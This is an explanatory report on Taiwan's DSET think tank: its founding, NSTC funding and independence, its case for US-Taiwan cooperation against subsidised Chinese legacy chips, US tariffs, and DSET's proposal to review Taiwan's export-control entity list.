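# DSET: Taiwan's Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology

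## Who founded DSET, who runs it and who pays for it

The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET, pronounced "D-set") is a think tank in Taipei that studies how new technology affects democracy and national security. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the government body that funds research, launched it on 2 October 2023. DSET's analysts write about semiconductors, drones, energy, artificial intelligence and Chinese disinformation. Across these subjects, they argue that Taiwan and other democracies should depend less on Chinese technology, and that Taiwan should have a recognised place in the supply chains that replace it. In a 2025 report, they made this argument about Chinese chips and called for joint action with the United States.

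### The setting

The NSTC has cabinet rank. It plans science policy, funds research and develops the country's science parks, according to Yuan Ze University's *News & Updates* page. It proposed a record budget of NT$159.6 billion (US$4.9 billion) for 2025, the Central News Agency's Focus Taiwan reported. It is also the lead authority under the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's framework law on AI.

Taiwan elects its president and legislature separately, and since 2024 different parties have controlled them. President Lai Ching-te's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) runs the cabinet, which includes the NSTC's minister. Two opposition parties, the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, together hold a majority in the legislature and can amend the budget or pass their own bills. At a Taipei symposium in September 2026, an American scholar said the deadlock had exposed institutional weaknesses that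 years of unified government had largely hidden, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan's political institutions 'failing' under divided government* (2026). Days earlier, lawmakers had rejected the cabinet's drone bill and passed a different one. Even when the government accepts DSET's advice, therefore, it may not be able to pass the laws needed to carry it out.

Much of DSET's work concerns chips. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is Taiwan's TSMC. In *振興科技提升研發效益*, a talk to university presidents, NSTC minister Wu Cheng-wen (2026) ranked Taiwan's foundries first in the world by revenue in 2024 and its chip designers second, behind those of the United States. The most advanced chips go into phones and AI servers. Mature-node chips, also called legacy chips, are made with older processes, usually 28 nanometres or larger, and go into cars, appliances and weapons.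 Governments can restrict trade in either kind through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad or to certain buyers.

### Founding and mission

The idea for DSET came out of a planning exercise. In 2022 the Minister of Science and Technology commissioned a Science and Technology White Paper, and the task force that worked on it picked out seven fields that mattered to the world and that Taiwan had the researchers to pursue. According to *How Can Science and Technology Policy Study Contribute to Better Democracy*, an article in the journal *East Asian Science, Technology and Society*, the seven were:

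- semiconductors and quantum technology
- space and low-orbit satellites
- information security
- artificial intelligence
- dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses
- precision medicine
- technology for reaching net-zero emissions

The 2022 task force put more emphasis than earlier white papers had on how research in these fields affects the environment, geopolitics, national security, economic growth and social change, and how each of these affects research. One of its main conclusions became DSET's assignment, which is to study those links and propose policy based on that research. This is close to an insider's account, since NCCU's *Research Projects*, a list from National Chengchi University in Taipei, lists DSET's president, Tu Wen-ling, as leader of an NSTC-funded planning project for the same journal in 2025.

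The government already had a science policy think tank, the Science & Technology Policy Research and Information Center (STPI), which dates from 1974 and describes itself as the main one. DSET added social science. The NSTC's grant for DSET falls under sociology, and its first aim is to strengthen research on how technology affects politics and society.

At the launch, Wu Tsung-tsong, then the NSTC minister, said that science policy reaches every group in society, well beyond the government and the technology giants, and that DSET's task was "systematic research on the effects and risks" of new technology. Chen Dung-sheng, a sociologist who convened DSET's advisory committee, acknowledged that no single think tank in Taiwan could do everything (Taipei Times, 2023). He suggested working with others, such as the Institute for National Defense and Security Research and, on economic questions,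 the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research.

DSET describes itself as a "national think tank" that bases its advice on the public needs of democracy and society and offers other countries a Taiwanese point of view. It names the cross-border spread of digital authoritarianism as the threat Taiwan faces, and it wants a technology strategy that protects democratic institutions, strengthens national security and promotes social equality. Its guiding values are democracy, inclusiveness, sustainability, resilience and innovation, with democracy ranked above the rest. DSET's English text calls this "the superiority of democracy", but the Chinese phrase is closer to "primacy".

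The same ranking explains the name, in which DSET put the "D" first to mark democracy as the core of its research. DSET also makes a pun on the acronym, "Let democracy set (the tone for the rest)", which works only in English. The institute's Chinese name puts technology first and translates as the Research Center for Technology, Democracy and Society.

DSET sets itself three tasks. It builds ties with think tanks abroad, particularly on China's influence and digital authoritarianism. It writes policy reports on technologies that matter to Taiwan but nobody has yet fully addressed. It also trains younger researchers, partly through a network of Taiwanese scholars with overseas doctorates.

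### Leadership and programmes

Tu Wen-ling, the president, is an academic at National Chengchi University. Her other projects in 2024 and 2025 concerned local energy democracy and a fair transition for Kaohsiung's petrochemical industry, topics not closely related to chip policy. The chief executive, Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang, trained as a lawyer and has a doctorate from Kyoto University. He worked on controls over sensitive technology at Japan's Science and Technology Agency before returning to Taiwan. According to his SEMICON Europa speaker profile, *Jeremy Chang*, he joined DSET in late 2023 to head its semiconductor group, since renamed the Economic Security Group, and became chief executive in September 2024.

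Two months later the Taiwan Foreign Correspondents' Club hosted DSET's leaders for an evening discussion and listed four research programmes with their directors. The table lists each post and its holder, with the latest date for which a dated source names that person in the post.

| Post | Holder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| President | Tu Wen-ling | June 2025 |
| Chief executive | Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang | October 2026 |
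| Director, Economic Security | Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang | November 2024 |
| Director, Climate Resilience and Sustainability | Tsaiying Lu | November 2024 |
| Director, Democratic Governance | Kai-Shen Huang | November 2024 |
| Director, National Security | Jerrel Chunkuei Lai | November 2024 |

Only Chang's position as chief executive is certain for late 2026. *C4ADS Announces New Partnership* (Shereikis, 2026) gave him that title in October. *Supply chain cooperation forum held in Taipei City* (2025), an article on the foreign ministry's news site, Taiwan Today, lists Tu as president. Undated profiles support two of the directorships. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang* describes Chang as still running economic security research alongside his main job, and the Global Taiwan Institute's *Kai-Shen Huang* lists Huang as director of Democratic Governance. The evidence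 for Lu and Lai is two years old. Lai's programme, at least, was still active in April 2026, when AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Drone Industry Take Off* (2026) quoted Lin Ting-wei, a non-resident fellow with the national security team.

The four programmes are narrower than the white paper's seven fields. None of their titles includes precision medicine, quantum technology or space, but two include "security". At the launch, the minister spoke mostly about society. A year later, the correspondents' club introduced DSET as a think tank on technology and national security.

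Drones have become one of the subjects DSET works on most. According to Focus Taiwan's *Experts highlight potential of Taiwan-Ukraine drone cooperation* (2026), its analysts presented research on Taiwan, Ukraine and Europe in April 2026, and Lin said that Taiwan had entered Europe's drone supply chain in an "invisible way". DSET also studies energy, which is both a climate issue and, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, a security issue.

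### Legal form and money

DSET's legal status is weak for a "national think tank", as it appears to run on a fixed-term research grant to a university. University records list a National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) research project under DSET's Chinese name, hosted by a unit at National Chengchi University and led by Tu. Under the *NSTC Directions for Research Project Subsidization* (2026), a university or research institution applies for the money for such projects and carries out the research.

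National Taiwan Ocean University's research database, which names Mu-Yi Chou as a co-investigator, lists the grant amounts for two years. The grant was NT$48.781 million for July 2023 to June 2024 (*Research Center for Technology, Democracy and Society( I )*, 2023) and NT$48.889 million for July 2024 to June 2025 (*Research Center for Technology, Democracy and Society( II )*, 2024). Each amount is about US$1.5 million, and the second is roughly 0.03 per cent of the budget that the NSTC proposed for 2025.

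NCCU lists the 2024–25 grant as the second year of five. Counting from July 2023, the fifth year would end on 30 June 2028. These records do not give the amounts for the later years, but if they matched the first two, the five-year total would be about NT$244 million (US$7.5 million). The records also do not show whether DSET has other income, such as ministry commissions, conference sponsorship or foreign funding.

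Taiwan next elects a president and a legislature in January 2028, and the new president takes office that May, about six weeks before the five years run out. The next government will therefore decide early in its term whether DSET continues, unless the present one gives it a more permanent form first.

In return for the money, the project promises to train researchers across disciplines, explain its findings to the public, build close relations with decision-makers and produce dozens of policy reports. The number of reports is easy to check but may not satisfy the sponsor for long. In his talk to the university presidents, Wu complained that ten years of rising research budgets had brought limited improvement in results. He wanted the state to stop managing scholarship by numbers and look at its influence on society and industry.

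### Can DSET disagree with its sponsor?

The complaint that Taiwanese think tanks are too close to the state predates DSET and applies to other institutes too. In a 2025 opinion article for the Taipei Times, Kuo Ruei, a political worker, reported that speakers at that year's Yushan Forum, a regional policy conference in Taipei, had described think tanks with strong financial and institutional ties to the government. The speakers included James Gomez of the Asia Centre and Tristan Liu of Taiwan Thinktank. Kuo argued that such ties might make policy discussion "relatively uniform" and leave Taiwan less flexible and less visible abroad. He also cited a 2017 warning from the Taiwan Competitiveness Forum that institutes become less independent when they compete for the same few sources of money.

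Kuo did not name DSET, but the description fits it. Its one documented funder is a cabinet-level body, and the grant expects DSET to have close relations with decision-makers. DSET has a plain conflict of interest on AI, because its researchers assess a law that their sponsor administers. DSET discloses the sponsorship in its mission statement, but the statement has no rule to protect researchers whose findings the NSTC dislikes, and it does not answer the charge of uniformity.

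There is still a good case for state funding. Wu Tsung-tsong argued at the launch that technology policy affects people who have no say when governments and large companies make it. Research on their behalf has no obvious buyer. In Taiwan, the private funders with the most interest in chip policy would be chip companies, and an institute that depended on their donations could hardly give disinterested advice on whether to restrict their exports. Kuo himself wanted the state to stay involved. He proposed a wider range of government commissions open to more institutes, a transparent system for evaluating them, and tax deductions for donors or baseline funding for think tanks that meet set standards.

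DSET's publications are better evidence of its independence from the government than its funding is, and its drone work is a useful test because the government is promoting the industry. In September 2026 the policy analyst Cathy Fang reported that Taiwan's exports had risen from 3,472 drones in 2024 to 122,726 in 2025 and 191,373 in the first half of 2026. But she cautioned that part of the European demand came from the war in Ukraine and might not outlast it, and that few foreign governments outside the United States had documented purchases. Battery cells and rare-earth magnets still came mostly from China, despite an official drive for supply chains without Chinese parts, as the Taipei Times reported in *As drone exports surge, stable foreign demand remains elusive* (2026).

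Those findings are unflattering to the government, so DSET can tell it when a policy is falling short. But Fang recommended grants tied to milestones, strategic stockpiles, long-term procurement and stricter rules on Chinese materials, all of which would extend what the government is already doing. She did not ask whether a drone industry free of Chinese parts is worth the cost. This is consistent with Kuo's worry, which was more about a narrow range of policy views than about censorship, but one would equally expect it from analysts who simply agree with the aim.

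Pressure can also come from the legislature. In February 2025 the president of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's leading research institution, protested against a cut to its budget and warned that it could give the impression that science was not a priority (Taipei Times, *Academia Sinica's head criticizes cut to its budget*, 2025). A five-year project has less protection than an institution of that standing, and an institute would be an easy target for cuts if opposition lawmakers came to see it as speaking for the cabinet.

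The Institute for National Defense and Security Research, one of the partners Chen had proposed, is more firmly established than DSET. It had 64 employees and an annual budget of NT$125 million (US$4.2 million) when President Tsai Ing-wen opened it in 2018, Jason Pan reported for the *Taipei Times*. That budget is about two and a half times DSET's grant. The institute answers to both the government and the legislature and has a mandate to present national reports to them. But it is hardly more distant from the government than DSET. Its first chairman was a former defence minister, and its offices were the defence ministry's old headquarters.

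Doublethink Lab is a non-profit association, founded in Taipei in September 2019, that tracks online information operations and the export of surveillance technology. Its work overlaps with DSET's on disinformation. Unlike DSET, which the NSTC sponsors, it has no ministry sponsor, but an early chairman, the information-warfare researcher Shen Po-yang, later became a DPP legislator. Taiwan's experts on Chinese influence are a small community, and organizations with different funders can still hold similar views.

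### Foreign partnerships

DSET's grant includes working with institutes abroad among its aims, through residencies, exchanges and joint research. In June 2025 DSET held a supply chain summit in Taipei with a research centre at National Chengchi University. Academics and company leaders came from Australia, France, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States. Stephen Yates of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, gave the keynote speech. The session on AI included the American software company Palantir, the Special Competitive Studies Project from the United States and the Institut Montaigne from France. The NSTC's minister attended, and Tu spoke of "think tank diplomacy", Taiwan Today reported. Because most governments do not recognise Taiwan, its researchers can sign agreements and hold meetings where its officials often cannot.

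DSET's most recent agreement is with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates the networks behind illicit and state-linked activity. Chang led a delegation to its offices in early October 2026, and on 13 October C4ADS announced a memorandum of understanding that covers shared goals and planned research. C4ADS gathers evidence on who trades with whom, which governments need to enforce export controls, and DSET turns such evidence into policy proposals. C4ADS expects access to Taiwanese expertise, and Chang hopes for a wider international network, according to Shereikis. The announcement did not specify a first project, budget or timetable.

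## The case for joining with the United States against Chinese chips

DSET wants governments as well as think tanks to cooperate on chips, starting with the governments of Taiwan and the United States. It made the case in *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom*, a report by its non-resident fellow Ho Ming-yen on how Chinese provinces and cities built up the country's chip industry. In the footnotes of a later article, Chang dates the report to 21 July 2025, a Monday. DSET issued a statement about the report the same day, so the Taipei Times was probably wrong to say it was released on a Wednesday.

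At the time, the Trump administration was threatening a 32 per cent duty on all Taiwanese goods and a separate tariff on chips. DSET replied that the United States should concentrate on containing China's chip industry instead of damaging Taiwan's, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan government think tank urges US cooperation on semiconductors* (2025).

DSET argues that national and local governments in China subsidise mature-node chip factories, and that the extra supply pushes prices below what unsubsidised competitors can sustain. As those competitors leave the market, manufacturers elsewhere, including weapons makers, come to depend on Chinese suppliers. Chang said that without countermeasures this would pose "tremendous challenges to the global democratic alliance". A tariff on Taiwanese chips would not close any Chinese factories, and he expected Washington's tariff investigation to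 make the problem worse.

Older chips are cheap but important. They made up 88 per cent of chips sold worldwide in 2023 but only 40 per cent of sales by value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West*, drawing on a US Commerce Department report, states that the worst American shortages during the pandemic were of chips at 40 nanometres or larger. By mid-2022, it adds, North American carmakers had cancelled production of more than 4.3 million vehicles. Jamestown, a Washington research institute, is close to DSET on this subject. Its article repeatedly cites DSET's earlier report *The Great Siege* (April 2025), and its analyst Sunny Cheung is also a DSET fellow. Cheung regards Chinese legacy chips as a critical and often overlooked threat to American security, according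 to Wu's *How China plans to control the world's legacy chips*.

### Who is building the factories

Ho had published a similar argument two months before the DSET report, in *The Accomplishments and Contradictions of China's Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2025). He took figures for Chinese capacity at each group of process nodes from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, and attributed the growth to local officials' incentives.

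Beijing judges those officials on local economic performance, so each province or city tries to build its own supply chain, from design to packaging, even if a neighbour already has one. Many also subsidise the phones, drones and electric cars that use the chips, which creates customers for the new factories. This leads to a lot of waste, but also to fierce competition, in which companies learn by producing and the survivors become capable, low-cost producers. Ho's examples include the memory makers CXMT in Hefei and YMTC in Wuhan.

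Ho called it "misguided" to see the expansion as a deliberate plan by Beijing to flood world markets. He pointed out that central officials had repeatedly warned against overcapacity and price wars and had encouraged companies to merge.

Chang puts more weight on Beijing's intentions. He wrote a chapter for Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang's *Semiconductors* (2025), the November 2025 issue of a quarterly on China from the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank. In it, he describes a "market-driven but state-commanded" system whose one purpose is to dominate global supply chains. He accepts Ho's account of local rivalry and says the central government may not even want the resulting overcapacity. But he treats the rivalry as the first stage of a process that ends with Beijing picking the winners.

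The chapter adds to Ho's account of local competition by describing how local governments finance the industry. They have moved from giving grants to buying shares through funds, and they often hire professional venture capitalists to run these funds. Citing Ho's report, Chang says that local governments supply more of the industry's capital than the national "Big Fund" that Western observers usually discuss.

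The other is a recent return to central control. The Big Fund's third phase sharply reduced the role of local governments and concentrated money on a few large companies, including the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong. Beijing also plans to merge hundreds of equipment and materials suppliers into about a dozen. Chang calls the result a "pseudo-IDM", because China is trying to get separate companies to work together like an integrated device manufacturer (IDM), a single company that designs and makes its own chips.

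Much of Chang's evidence comes from what Chinese scholars and commentators have written about their own system. That is good evidence of how Chinese strategists think, but weaker evidence that the strategy works as they describe.

The difference between Ho and Chang matters for policy. If Beijing directs the expansion, Washington could bargain with Beijing to slow it. If dozens of local governments drive it, a promise from Beijing may not bind them, and other countries would do better to protect their own markets. DSET mostly proposes protecting markets.

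### How much of the market China has

Estimates of China's share depend on what the analyst counts. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) put mature-node capacity in China at 1.2 million wafers a month in 2015 and 3.0 million in 2023. World capacity rose from 6 million to 8.5 million over the same years, so China's share went from 20 to about 35 per cent. 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Nikkei report, gives a newer SEMI forecast that covers only Chinese companies and only 8-inch wafers, a smaller size used for many older chips.

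| Year | What is counted | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mature-node capacity | 35% | SIA |
| 2024 | Mature-node chips produced | 34% | TrendForce, in Congressional Research Service |
| 2026 (forecast) | 8-inch capacity of Chinese companies | 22% | SEMI, in 快科技 |
| 2027 (forecast) | Mature-node market | 47% | TrendForce, in Focus Taiwan |
| 2030 (forecast) | Mature-node capacity | Over 38% | Congressional Research Service, from IDC data |

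The most recent figure for China's share that is not a forecast is therefore about a third. DSET prefers the forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, that China will have 47 per cent in 2027. In that forecast, Taiwan's share falls from 43 per cent in 2023 to 36 per cent, and the United States' from 5 to 4. The congressional researchers project a much slower rise, with China passing 38 per cent by 2030, "if not sooner". DSET also dates TrendForce's 34 per cent to 2023, a year earlier than the congressional briefing does, so either China's share did not change that year or one of them has the wrong date.

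China made 484.28 billion chips of all kinds in 2025, up from 108.72 billion in 2015, as Wang (2026) reported in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*.

When DSET wrote its reports, the main complaint was about prices. Chen reported in *SMIC earnings signal potential price war in mature-node chip market* that SMIC had record revenue but sharply lower profitability in early 2025, and that SMIC and Hua Hong were cutting prices aggressively. Jamestown reported that SMIC was selling 28-nanometre products at 60 per cent of the market price.

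The market has since turned. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries were at full capacity, raising prices and making money on mature nodes in the first half of 2026. Some are still struggling. Wang (2026), in *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push*, described a Guangzhou foundry that was seeking new capital despite persistent losses and negative gross margins.

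The recovery is partly due to other companies moving to more profitable business. In February 2026 TSMC and Samsung announced that they would cut back or close some 8-inch lines, and many of the orders went to Chinese companies, 快科技 reported. This supports DSET's warning about dependence, but the cause is different from the one DSET described. TSMC is leaving part of the market because advanced chips are more profitable, and a tariff on Chinese chips would do little to change that. Hsiao also found that most of the Chinese foundries' new strength came from Chinese customers, so it is weak evidence of how far foreign manufacturers depend on them.

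Some analysts doubted from the start that Chinese chips would flood the market. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that Chinese companies would find this hard to do, and that governments should worry about dumping only if factories ran at 99 to 100 per cent of capacity for two or three years without a wider supply crisis. The factories are full in 2026 but do not yet meet that test, because they have been full for a much shorter time and supply is tight worldwide.

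### What DSET wants governments to do

According to Focus Taiwan, *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom* calls for "managed capacity planning and joint R&D between non-Chinese firms", along with limits on Chinese imports and support for specialised processes. Ho also proposed controls on exports of the raw materials that mature-node factories use. The press accounts describe each proposal in a sentence or two, without costs or a timetable.

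Capacity planning is meant to stop non-Chinese companies from expanding the same process at once, which lowers prices until they all lose money. A chip factory takes years to build and costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. If companies agreed beforehand who would add what capacity, each could expect to fill its factory. But competition law in the United States and Europe generally forbids competitors to agree on output, so governments would have to grant an exemption or do the planning themselves. Customers might also pay more.

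The plan would fail without limits on Chinese imports, because any restraint by other producers would leave more of the market to China. Import limits would reserve some customers for non-Chinese factories, at those customers' expense.

Specialised processes are versions of an older node adapted to a particular job, such as handling high voltages or reading a sensor. They let a foundry compete on something other than price. TechInsights' *China's IC Market Flooding* says that TSMC already sells its older processes on service and trust, although all the non-Chinese foundries it discusses have faced price pressure at 28 nanometres and above. Demand for AI has since created another opening. Liang's *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging* (2026) describes fast-growing demand for mature processes to make parts such as silicon interposers, the layers that connect several chips inside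 one package. DSET wants governments to promote this kind of market.

Joint research would spread the cost of improving these processes among companies with thin margins. Mature processes still have plenty of room for improvement. Silicon carbide and gallium nitride, for example, allow chips with large features to handle more power and heat.

The controls on materials are the riskiest proposal. A factory can keep using a machine for years after a government bans further sales, but it constantly needs new wafers, gases and chemicals. Controls on these materials could therefore slow factories China has already built. Ho said the precision of the controls would help determine whether democracies could contain the expansion.

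But China can also withhold materials. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* found that critical chip materials remained heavily concentrated there and would take a long time to replace. Beijing already requires licences to export gallium, germanium and rare earths. Export controls on China also encourage Chinese companies to find local suppliers. Chinese-made equipment made up about 35 per cent of the tools installed in China's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026).

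Ho proposes putting most of these measures into a single chip-sector agreement between the United States, Europe and East Asian producers such as Taiwan and South Korea. Members would agree on tariffs and limits on outbound investment, trade freely along the supply chain and coordinate capacity. Taiwan has an interest in such a deal because it had the largest share of the mature-node market in 2023, and free trade within the group would remove the American tariff it feared.

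American chipmakers want some of the same things. In a submission to the US Trade Representative, SIA (2025) urged close coordination with allied governments and warned against measures that might inadvertently harm its own industry. But Mathieu Duchâtel, introducing the issue that carries Chang's chapter, wrote that coordinated trade defence by the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan seemed "out of reach" for the moment.

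Chang's chapter is less ambitious. It proposes combining export controls with incentives for allied countries to produce chips together, and strengthening supply routes through East and Southeast Asia that avoid China. Chang acknowledges that this is difficult because Chinese companies are investing in the same region through joint ventures and acquisitions. A chip from Malaysia may come from a Chinese-owned plant, so a rule based only on the country of origin would miss it.

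### TSMC and the silicon shield

The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island, because a war would cut off chips that China, the United States and everyone else use. Taiwan has a large lead in foundry work. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book promoted by one of Taiwan's government offices abroad, puts the island's share of the foundry market at over 78 per cent. TrendForce puts TSMC's share alone at 72.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

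DSET's case for cooperation does not rely on the shield. Chang's chapter never mentions it, and in its July 2025 statement DSET asked for American help because of a shared danger from Chinese suppliers. According to Wu, Chang stressed at DSET's 2024 forum on chips that governments had been building economic security into their defence, foreign and trade policies since 2018. A Taipei Times editorial on the July statement added its own argument about TSMC, that Washington should make sure the company never came under Chinese influence.

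DSET's figures suggest that Taiwan's silicon shield is weaker in mature chips than in advanced ones, where TSMC's hold on the market is strongest. TrendForce expects China to overtake Taiwan in mature nodes in 2027, and a country that can buy its older chips from China has less reason to worry about losing Taiwan's.

"Silicon Shield 2.0" is the sociologist Wu Jieh-min's name for his own revision of the silicon shield idea, not a DSET position. In September 2024 the Taipei Times also called for more than the original shield, arguing that Taiwan could not count on its chip industry alone to prevent an attack.

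*Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) points out that economic dependence does not automatically lead to a military commitment, and that countries that depend on a supplier may look for others. DSET's proposed agreement would tie the United States more closely to Taiwan's chip industry, but it would not oblige anyone to defend Taiwan.

### The case for making chips in America

Many Americans who share DSET's fear of Chinese suppliers would still not want to rely on Taiwan. China claims the island and could blockade it. A carmaker that switches from a Chinese foundry to a Taiwanese one avoids the risk of a Chinese export ban, but a war in the Taiwan Strait would still stop its production lines. They would argue that the United States needs factories at home no matter how friendly or efficient Taiwan is, and that the pandemic showed how much a shortage of cheap parts can cost.

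The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* makes a moderate version of this argument. It recommends "a realistic degree of onshoring" as insurance, with public incentives open to companies from partner countries. It also accepts that the United States would remain heavily dependent on foreign partners even if onshoring succeeded.

This is a strong reason to build American factories, which DSET's proposals do not fully answer, but a weaker reason to tax Taiwanese chips. Hoover's plan relies on incentives and invites Taiwanese companies to take part, which fits with Chang's idea of allied co-production. President Trump instead threatened TSMC with a tax of up to 100 per cent unless it built plants in the United States. The argument for tariffs therefore depends on whether they bring factories that subsidies would not. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan economists upbeat as U.S. tariff landscape shifts*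 (2026) reports that in February 2026 Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, citing the *New York Times*, said that successive American governments had tried to rely less on Taiwanese chips with "limited results".

### Washington's tariffs and the chips they miss

A few days before Liu spoke, the US Supreme Court had ruled against Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, the country-by-country duties behind the 32 per cent threat. The chip tariffs are based on other laws. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain semiconductors under Section 232, which allows tariffs on grounds of national security. The tariff resulted from the investigation that Chang had criticised six months earlier.

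Chinese chips face separate duties under Section 301, the law against unfair trade practices. The rate has been 50 per cent since January 2025. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative found that China was using unreasonable means to dominate the industry, which is close to DSET's diagnosis, and announced a further tariff. The further tariff is set at zero until 23 June 2027, and the government must announce the new rate by 24 May 2027, according to *Blank Slate Or Bargaining Chip?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. The zero rate avoided upsetting a one-year trade truce with China and left Trump something to bargain with.

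Even the 50 per cent tariff may be too low to do what DSET wants. If SMIC's 40 per cent discount carried through to the finished chip, the tariff would raise the chip's price to only about 90 per cent of the market level. TechInsights thought attempts to block China's foundries or impose tariffs on them were likely to fail.

A bigger problem is that most Chinese chips enter the United States inside finished products, and customs officers would have to take those products apart to find them, at great expense, as a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) pointed out. Neither the Section 301 tariffs nor the January 2026 tariff applied to finished goods when Sheppard Mullin described them, so a manufacturer can avoid the duty on a Chinese chip by putting it into an appliance before shipping it. The manufacturer may even have a reason to move assembly out of the United States, since an American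 factory that imports the same chip has to pay the duty.

DSET's call for limits on Chinese imports will not achieve much unless it covers products that contain Chinese chips. One remedy is to make importers declare where the chips in their products come from and pay duty on the Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service lists tariffs on embedded Chinese chips among the options for Congress, but notes that other American tariffs have exempted electronics. Such a rule would raise prices for consumers and require records that many manufacturers may not keep. It would work better if Europe and Japan adopted it too, since manufacturers could then use one set of records for all three markets.

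So far Washington has mostly acted alone. Congress is considering joint action, but through pressure more than negotiation. A pair of bills would give allied countries 150 days to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

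## Whether Taiwan should copy American export controls

Taiwan already copies much of the American export control system by choice. Since 2022 its government has restricted most of the foreign buyers that Washington restricts, and in a trade agreement signed in February 2026 it promised to bring its rules closer to the American ones. DSET supports this cooperation but wants Taiwan to decide for itself which buyers to restrict. DSET set out that view in August 2026, while Taiwan's government was working out how to stop smugglers from sending AI servers through the island to China.

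### How Taiwan's system works

Taiwan restricts exports by product and by buyer. The Diplomat (2025) described its controls as traditionally far narrower than the American ones. The restricted products are called "strategic high-tech commodities". According to Modern Diplomacy's *Taiwan Ramps Up Tech Export Controls as Security Pressures Mount* (2025), Taiwan chooses them by following the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, although Taiwan is not a member.

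The rules also depend on the destination. China is on Taiwan's list of restricted areas, but only for twelve classes of chipmaking equipment. Finished chips and the main materials for wafers are not included, Taiwan's Public Television Service reported in November 2026. The controls cover some ten thousand items for other restricted areas. Chung Chia-pin, a DPP legislator, raised this difference with the economy minister in July, according to the Central News Agency.

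Taiwan's entity list names foreign companies and institutes, and a Taiwanese exporter needs a licence before selling strategic goods to any of them. In June 2025 the Ministry of Economic Affairs added 601 names, including the Chinese technology company Huawei and the chip foundry SMIC. The ministry told exporters to check their customers and assess the risk of each deal. Customs officers inspect shipments and block those without a licence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Taipei*.

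### What DSET proposes

Wang Tsai-yi, a non-resident fellow at DSET, compared Taiwan's list with the US Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. DSET released her report, "Alignment and Challenge", on 28 August 2026. She found that 1,490 entities were on both lists by the end of 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). Taiwan had listed 55.36 per cent of the entities that the United States added between 2018 and 2025, and 79.7 per cent of those added from 2023 to 2025. By the same measure, Japan's overlap with the American list is only about 7 per cent.

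Wang counted 1,204 entities that both governments added after 2018. If those make up the 55.36 per cent, Washington listed about 2,175 entities in that period and Taiwan omitted about 970 of them.

The overlap jumped to 60.79 per cent in 2022 and has been above 70 per cent since. Wang linked the change to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to Taiwan's growing importance in supply chains. Taiwan has not reviewed the American listings from before 2022, so she wants the International Trade Administration, which keeps Taiwan's list, to start with those.

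She wants officials to add only the entities "so prominent that they should be included", chosen with Taiwan's own economic security in mind. They could do this without new legislation, as they did in June 2025, which is a considerable advantage while the opposition controls the legislature.

The 2022 cut-off is a sensible place to start, but about a fifth of the American listings from 2023 to 2025 are missing too. A review should establish whether officials rejected those names or had not yet reached them. Taiwanese firms' sales to each missing entity would also be a better guide than its prominence, because smugglers have good reason to use obscure companies and a famous Chinese institute may buy nothing from Taiwan.

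### One sale under two laws

Wang's example of a buyer missing from Taiwan's list is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker that the United States listed in 2018. She cited reports that it could serve as a covert chip factory, or "underground fab", for Huawei. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells it a component that both governments class as sensitive.

American law applies if the component came from the United States or falls under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese company then needs an American licence. If it ships without one, the Commerce Department can fine it or restrict the company's access to American technology. The Diplomat reported that TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion or more under American controls. But American officials cannot stop a container in a Taiwanese port, and they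 may have no case if the component has no link to American technology.

Taiwanese officials can stop the container only if they have a basis in Taiwanese law. The sale does not break the rules on buyers, because Fujian Jinhua is not on Taiwan's list. It might break a rule on products, for example if the component belonged to one of the twelve classes of chipmaking equipment. Otherwise the authorities can warn the seller that it may be violating American law, or look for another offence. When they made their first known detentions of alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

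If a review led Taiwan to list Fujian Jinhua, the seller would need a Taiwanese licence whether or not the component contained American technology. Officials could refuse the licence, and customs could block the shipment. They would still have trouble stopping a sale to an unlisted trading company that then passed the component on to Jinhua.

### The case for full alignment

Supporters of full alignment can reply that reviewing buyers one at a time takes longer than setting up a new company. In November 2026 the United States listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the suspected diversion of advanced chips. One was a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*. If Taiwan adopted every American listing automatically, its exporters would need a Taiwanese licence to supply such companies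 from the day they were listed. Under DSET's approach, Taiwan's rules on buyers would allow sales to continue until officials in Taipei reached a decision.

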